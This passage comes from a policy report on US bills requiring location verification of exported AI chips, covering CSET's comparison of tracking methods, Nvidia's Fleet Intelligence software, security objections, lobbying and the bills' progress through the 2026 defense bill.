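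Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained in an interview that every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Avellar and Grunewald, however, rate return requests, a kind of mail-in inspection, as highly effective. They acknowledge that an owner might send in a replica or a different chip with a false serial number, so the disagreement may be about how reliably embassy staff would notice the substitution.

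CSET compared the two methods that passed, pings and inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, probably because adding a chip to a ping system costs almost nothing, while inspectors have to make more or longer visits as the number of chips grows.

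The result is strong evidence that pings are cheaper than inspections for screening large numbers of chips, but it depends on the range of assumptions in the model. It could be wrong if all of the millions of scenarios underestimate how often smugglers would steal keys or keep chips offline. CSET still recommends inspections, to investigate the leads that pings generate.

CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The cost figures for pings in the table above, which Avellar and Grunewald take from the IAPS proposal, are small compared with the profits of a large chip designer. They cover firmware and landmark servers but not the staff who would follow up the alerts.

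Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying another outlet's account of the study, reports that CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best. A ping could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that it had moved to a different company's data centre nearby. CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

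CSET makes three main recommendations for designing a system:

- BIS should let companies choose their own method at first, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one.
- A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and checking that it is there, even after several resales.
- An independent organisation certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

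The first resembles the June amendment but would be stricter. Feldgoise would limit companies to methods that meet all four criteria, which currently means inspections or pings but not attestations. The second addresses a loophole for smugglers. If responsibility passed to each new owner, the person required to report a missing chip might be the one who sold it to China.

### Whether the technology is ready

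In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises his interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

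Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His account alone would not be conclusive because he supports the bill, and Nvidia's own product is better evidence.

Nvidia announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a program that sends information about their chips to an online service, where they can monitor their machines' condition and use. TechRound reported that the software would also measure the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia compared its accuracy with that of other internet-based services. By late November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

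Nvidia first presented the software as optional but has begun to require it. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a rule that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It will also continue to inspect customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no start date, no list of the chips covered and no penalty for customers that refuse.

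The software is not yet the system that CSET recommends. Nvidia runs it and profits from the sales that it might call into question. Nvidia says the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. (Nvidia calls this function "attestation", but it is different from the company statements that the bill calls attestations.) The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can use the monitoring functions but not the identity check, so its location reports are easier to fake.

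This limit may come more from the software than from the chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary ping-based check has already worked on the H100. If so, older chips might support a stronger check, although a prototype doesn't show how well the check would work on hundreds of thousands of machines.

The association's claim that the check is "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend when the check only has to distinguish Malaysia from China. It is still fair to call the check "untested" against owners who are trying to defeat it. The Chip Security Act needs a check that works on such owners, but Nvidia's experience so far comes mostly from customers who chose to install the software. Before relying on pings, Commerce could pay a team of specialists to try to cheat the system and publish how often they succeeded.

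### Whether tracking would make chips less secure

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a tracking mechanism could become a target. American military, medical and industrial systems use the same chips that companies export, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive systems are or disable them. The Center compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The government insisted the chip was secure, but a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious design flaw in 1994.

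The comparison to the Clipper chip fits a ping less well than it fits the mechanisms the Center feared most. The Clipper chip had a backdoor, a deliberate way around its own security. A chip that answers a ping only has to sign a random number. The reply need not contain the user's data or describe the computation, and the server gains no power to change or stop the computation. The Center was also responding to the May 2025 text, which still included a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips; later drafts dropped it.

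Some risk remains because any new software that accepts outside messages can contain mistakes. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the ping function only a limited connection to the rest of the chip, to reduce the damage from a flaw. The June amendment would not apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, but American data centres might still have the code if manufacturers used the same firmware everywhere. The location records would also need protection, since foreign intelligence services would be interested in a complete list of where advanced chips are.

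The effect on privacy depends on what the software collects besides location. The CAIS Action Fund says that data-centre operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, and that power use could reveal when a company is training a model. It considers confirming that a chip is within a 50-mile radius a modest addition. This is reasonable for a check that sends only a signed reply. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends much more, so customers who worry about surveillance have more reason to object to it than to the minimum needed to comply with the bill.

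Foreign buyers may not accept these distinctions. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building in kill switches and distinguished them from optional software that the user controls. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

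The November 2026 requirement weakens part of that defence because the software will no longer be optional for cloud companies outside the United States. Requiring the software still does not make it a backdoor. According to TechRound, Nvidia said in 2025 that the software gave it no way to control or interfere with customers' machines.

Critics also worry that location checks would lead to stronger controls later, and Foster has given them some grounds for this. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Unlike a timed ping, such a system could stop a chip from working.

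## Lobbying and progress through Congress

The Chip Security Act won wide support in committee but had no sure route to a final vote until July 2026, when senators moved to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has advanced further as a standalone bill, having passed the full Senate, but it is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to include in the defense bill.

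| | Chip Security Act | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | S. 1705, May 2025 (Cotton) | April 2025 (Rounds and Warner) |
| House bill | H.R. 3447, May 2025 (Huizenga) | December 2025 |
| Furthest vote | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, March 26, 2026 | Full Senate, May 20, 2026 |
| Place in the 2026 defense bill | Leaders agreed to include it | Not among the three chip bills in the agreement |

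### Nvidia and the 2025 defense bill

Shortly before Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of the company's AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

The first big fight over putting chip rules in the defense bill was about the GAIN AI Act, a separate proposal sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chipmakers to give American customers priority for advanced chips. In early December 2025, The National (2025) reported that Huang had met members of the Senate Banking Committee to push them to remove a provision that would make it harder to sell chips to China. He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but argued that a law requiring this would harm the United States (Webull,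 *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*). Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defense bill, which did not include the Chip Security Act either.

Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. US lobbying filings list the issues a company lobbied on but give its spending only as a total, so that sum is hard to tie to a single bill. The sum also doesn't show what Nvidia spent on the Chip Security Act. Much of the public opposition to that bill came from trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs.

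Huang continued to meet senators in private. In a 2026 statement, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised him for dining privately with Republican senators after declining to testify at a public hearing. She asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill bipartisan bills on chip exports, but she did not establish that he had.

### A unanimous vote for a milder bill

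In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a substitute that let Commerce accept audits. The vote suggests that chip tracking has few committed opponents among the lawmakers who work on export controls. It is weaker evidence of support for the original bill, which would have required location verification for every exported chip.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said at the time that the bill had benefited from "industry feedback" and the Trump administration's technical assistance. This may help explain why later drafts addressed several industry complaints, for instance by adding a waiver in case foreign chipmakers gained from the rules. Rehman assumes that industry pressure also lengthened the bill's deadlines. That is plausible, but Rehman offers no direct evidence, and Commerce may also have wanted more time.

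### The commercial arguments

The direct cost of tracking would be small for Nvidia. The landmark servers would cost at most about $12.5 million a year, while Nvidia made $2.4 billion last quarter from selling less advanced chips to China alone, according to Faisal.

Lost customers could cost much more. A foreign government or cloud company might not want an American system monitoring its machines. Huang told senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Nvidia's tracking software (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A buyer that turned to a foreign supplier might be hard to win back, because it would have built its data centres and trained its engineers around that supplier's chips.

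Huang has made a similar argument about export limits in general. According to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*, he maintained that limiting the performance of chips for Chinese buyers would drive those buyers away without slowing Beijing's progress. On this view, the United States gains influence when other countries build their AI systems on American technology and loses it when they find another supplier.

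Chip companies also have limited control over their products after the first sale. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion happens further down the supply chain and that identifying the final users is difficult because "they're not my customers". A tracking rule could make an exporter responsible for machines that several other companies have handled.

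These objections have some merit, but the Chip Security Act would not ban any sale that is now legal, so any lost sales would come from buyers who refused the checks. Nvidia's plan to require its own software for foreign neoclouds should show how common such refusals are. A law would also bind Nvidia and its American rival AMD equally, whereas a company that tracks its chips voluntarily might lose customers to an American competitor that doesn't. The law would not bind Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, so the objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer.

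Supporters argue that the US cannot safely export powerful chips without knowing where they end up. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the US needed "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that making chips harder to steal would protect American jobs and industry.

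Chipmakers may have too little reason to stop smuggling on their own, because they earn the same revenue from a chip whether or not it is later smuggled, at least until the government investigates.

Supporters also argue that tracking could make exports to trusted buyers easier. If a Malaysian cloud company could show that its chips had stayed in its data centre, BIS would have less reason to refuse it a licence for more. The November rule already does something similar by exempting US-owned buyers whose sellers report to BIS. However, BIS would have to decide separately to relax its licensing rules, so buyers might have to accept the checks before getting anything in return.

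Some supporters have a financial interest in the bill. Companies that endorsed it in June 2026 sell tracking technology and would gain customers from a federal requirement. Their endorsement is weak evidence that a mandate is worth its cost, though they may know a good deal about what the technology can do. Nvidia could also benefit if Commerce accepted its existing software, because competitors without a similar product would have to build or buy one.

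### The defense bill in 2026

Each chamber of Congress writes its own version of the NDAA. Negotiators then agree on a single text, and both chambers vote on the whole package. A chip bill included in that package can become law without a separate vote, and few members want to reject the entire defense bill over one provision.

Huizenga submitted the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House version on June 28, 2026. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may consider, so submission did not guarantee a vote.

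The Senate effort became public in mid-July. *Tech* (2026), a news article that Senator Banks's office republished, reported that the Senate's manager's amendment would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. A manager's amendment is a package of changes put forward by the senators in charge of a bill. Banks and Warren had led the push for all three. The two related bills would limit sales to China directly:

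- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment to China and press US allies to do the same.

The technology industry opposed all three bills, though its lobbying differed from bill to bill. China's government also objected. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) described the plan to put the bills in the NDAA as a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

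Senate Democrats caused the first delay on July 14 by voting against starting debate on the defense bill. They opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, and their vote had little to do with chips. Three months later, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The chip bills therefore still depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

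Joining the three bills could help the Chip Security Act, because lawmakers who care most about banning Blackwell sales have a reason to support the whole package. But a dispute over either of the other bills could delay all three, and the MATCH Act in particular affects foreign companies and allied governments that have no direct stake in chip tracking.

### What changed in November

In November 2026, news organisations reported that Huang had undisclosed personal ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, which the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. US authorities also suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

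Huang denies giving the former executive any confidential information. On December 3, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

The controversy quickly improved the bills' prospects. *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on November 10 that lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to act. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that there was "a developing consensus" in Congress on limiting China's access to advanced chips. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026), which carried Johnson's remarks, also quoted a Senate aide as saying that Republicans were keen to put new restrictions in the defense bill.

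The allegations gave lawmakers a political reason to act but little new evidence about whether location checks work. The case for tracking still rested mainly on older evidence, such as the Super Micro indictment and the processors missing from Megaspeed's sites.

### The hearing of December 3

The last to approve was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in the Senate. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the three bills in the defense bill, and Faisal reports that Scott signed off shortly before opening a public hearing with Huang on December 3. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills. Because Scott signed off before the hearing, Huang's testimony cannot have caused the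 endorsement, though weeks of pressure on Nvidia may have contributed.

In his opening statement at the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who had disputed in May 2025 that chips were being smuggled, then conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This makes it much harder for Nvidia to oppose the bill by arguing that smuggling is unproven.

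In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. That wording leaves open how thoroughly Nvidia checked its buyers. Warren accused Huang of spending years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

In the same statement, Huang said that Nvidia was deploying Fleet Intelligence and had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. He also acknowledged that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

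The statement did not endorse or oppose any bill, but it repeated the principle that America should have the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. That is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which Huang had opposed a year earlier. When Banks said that Nvidia had lobbied against his bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?", Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. Nvidia could likewise favour tracking chips while opposing a law that requires it, so its use of Fleet Intelligence does not mean it supports the Chip Security Act.

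Warren, who backs all three bills, said that every exported chip "should be tagged" to show which country it ends up in. The June 2026 amendment would not guarantee this, since Commerce could rely on audits instead.

### The administration's position

The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July, when *Tech* suggested that their inclusion in the Senate amendment might force it to take one. When Newsweek asked for comment on the day of the hearing, White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton said that America's most advanced chips must not go to "Chinese shell companies", but did not address the bills. During the hearing, President Trump said that the federal investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)).

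The administration's earlier actions give mixed evidence of its position. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, and Huizenga and Moolenaar have presented the Chip Security Act as a way to carry out that plan. But exploring a technology is a much smaller commitment than requiring it, and agencies often give technical help on bills they do not endorse. Faisal also reports that Nvidia had the White House's backing in 2025 when it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act.

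The Commerce Department's position also matters because it would write the tracking rule. Lawmakers have criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the government's oversight of Nvidia's exports. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

Trump may accept the chip bills to get the rest of the defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants more defense spending and continued funding for the Iran war, so he will have to accept almost anything in the bill. This is probably right, but Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

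Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. His estimate covers the measures as a group, not the Chip Security Act alone. He expected Congress and the president to trade concessions.

### Where the bills stood on December 7, 2026

As of December 7, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not yet law. Negotiators had not published a final defense bill, and neither chamber had voted on one. Scott said in an interview that day that the three chip bills "could" accompany the next legislation the president signs (EconoTimes, *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*, 2026). Negotiators could still change the wording or drop a bill, as happened with the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

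For the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to advance, the House must pass the Senate's text or negotiators must add it to the defense bill. Both this bill and the Chip Security Act must pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If either does not, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start over in both chambers.
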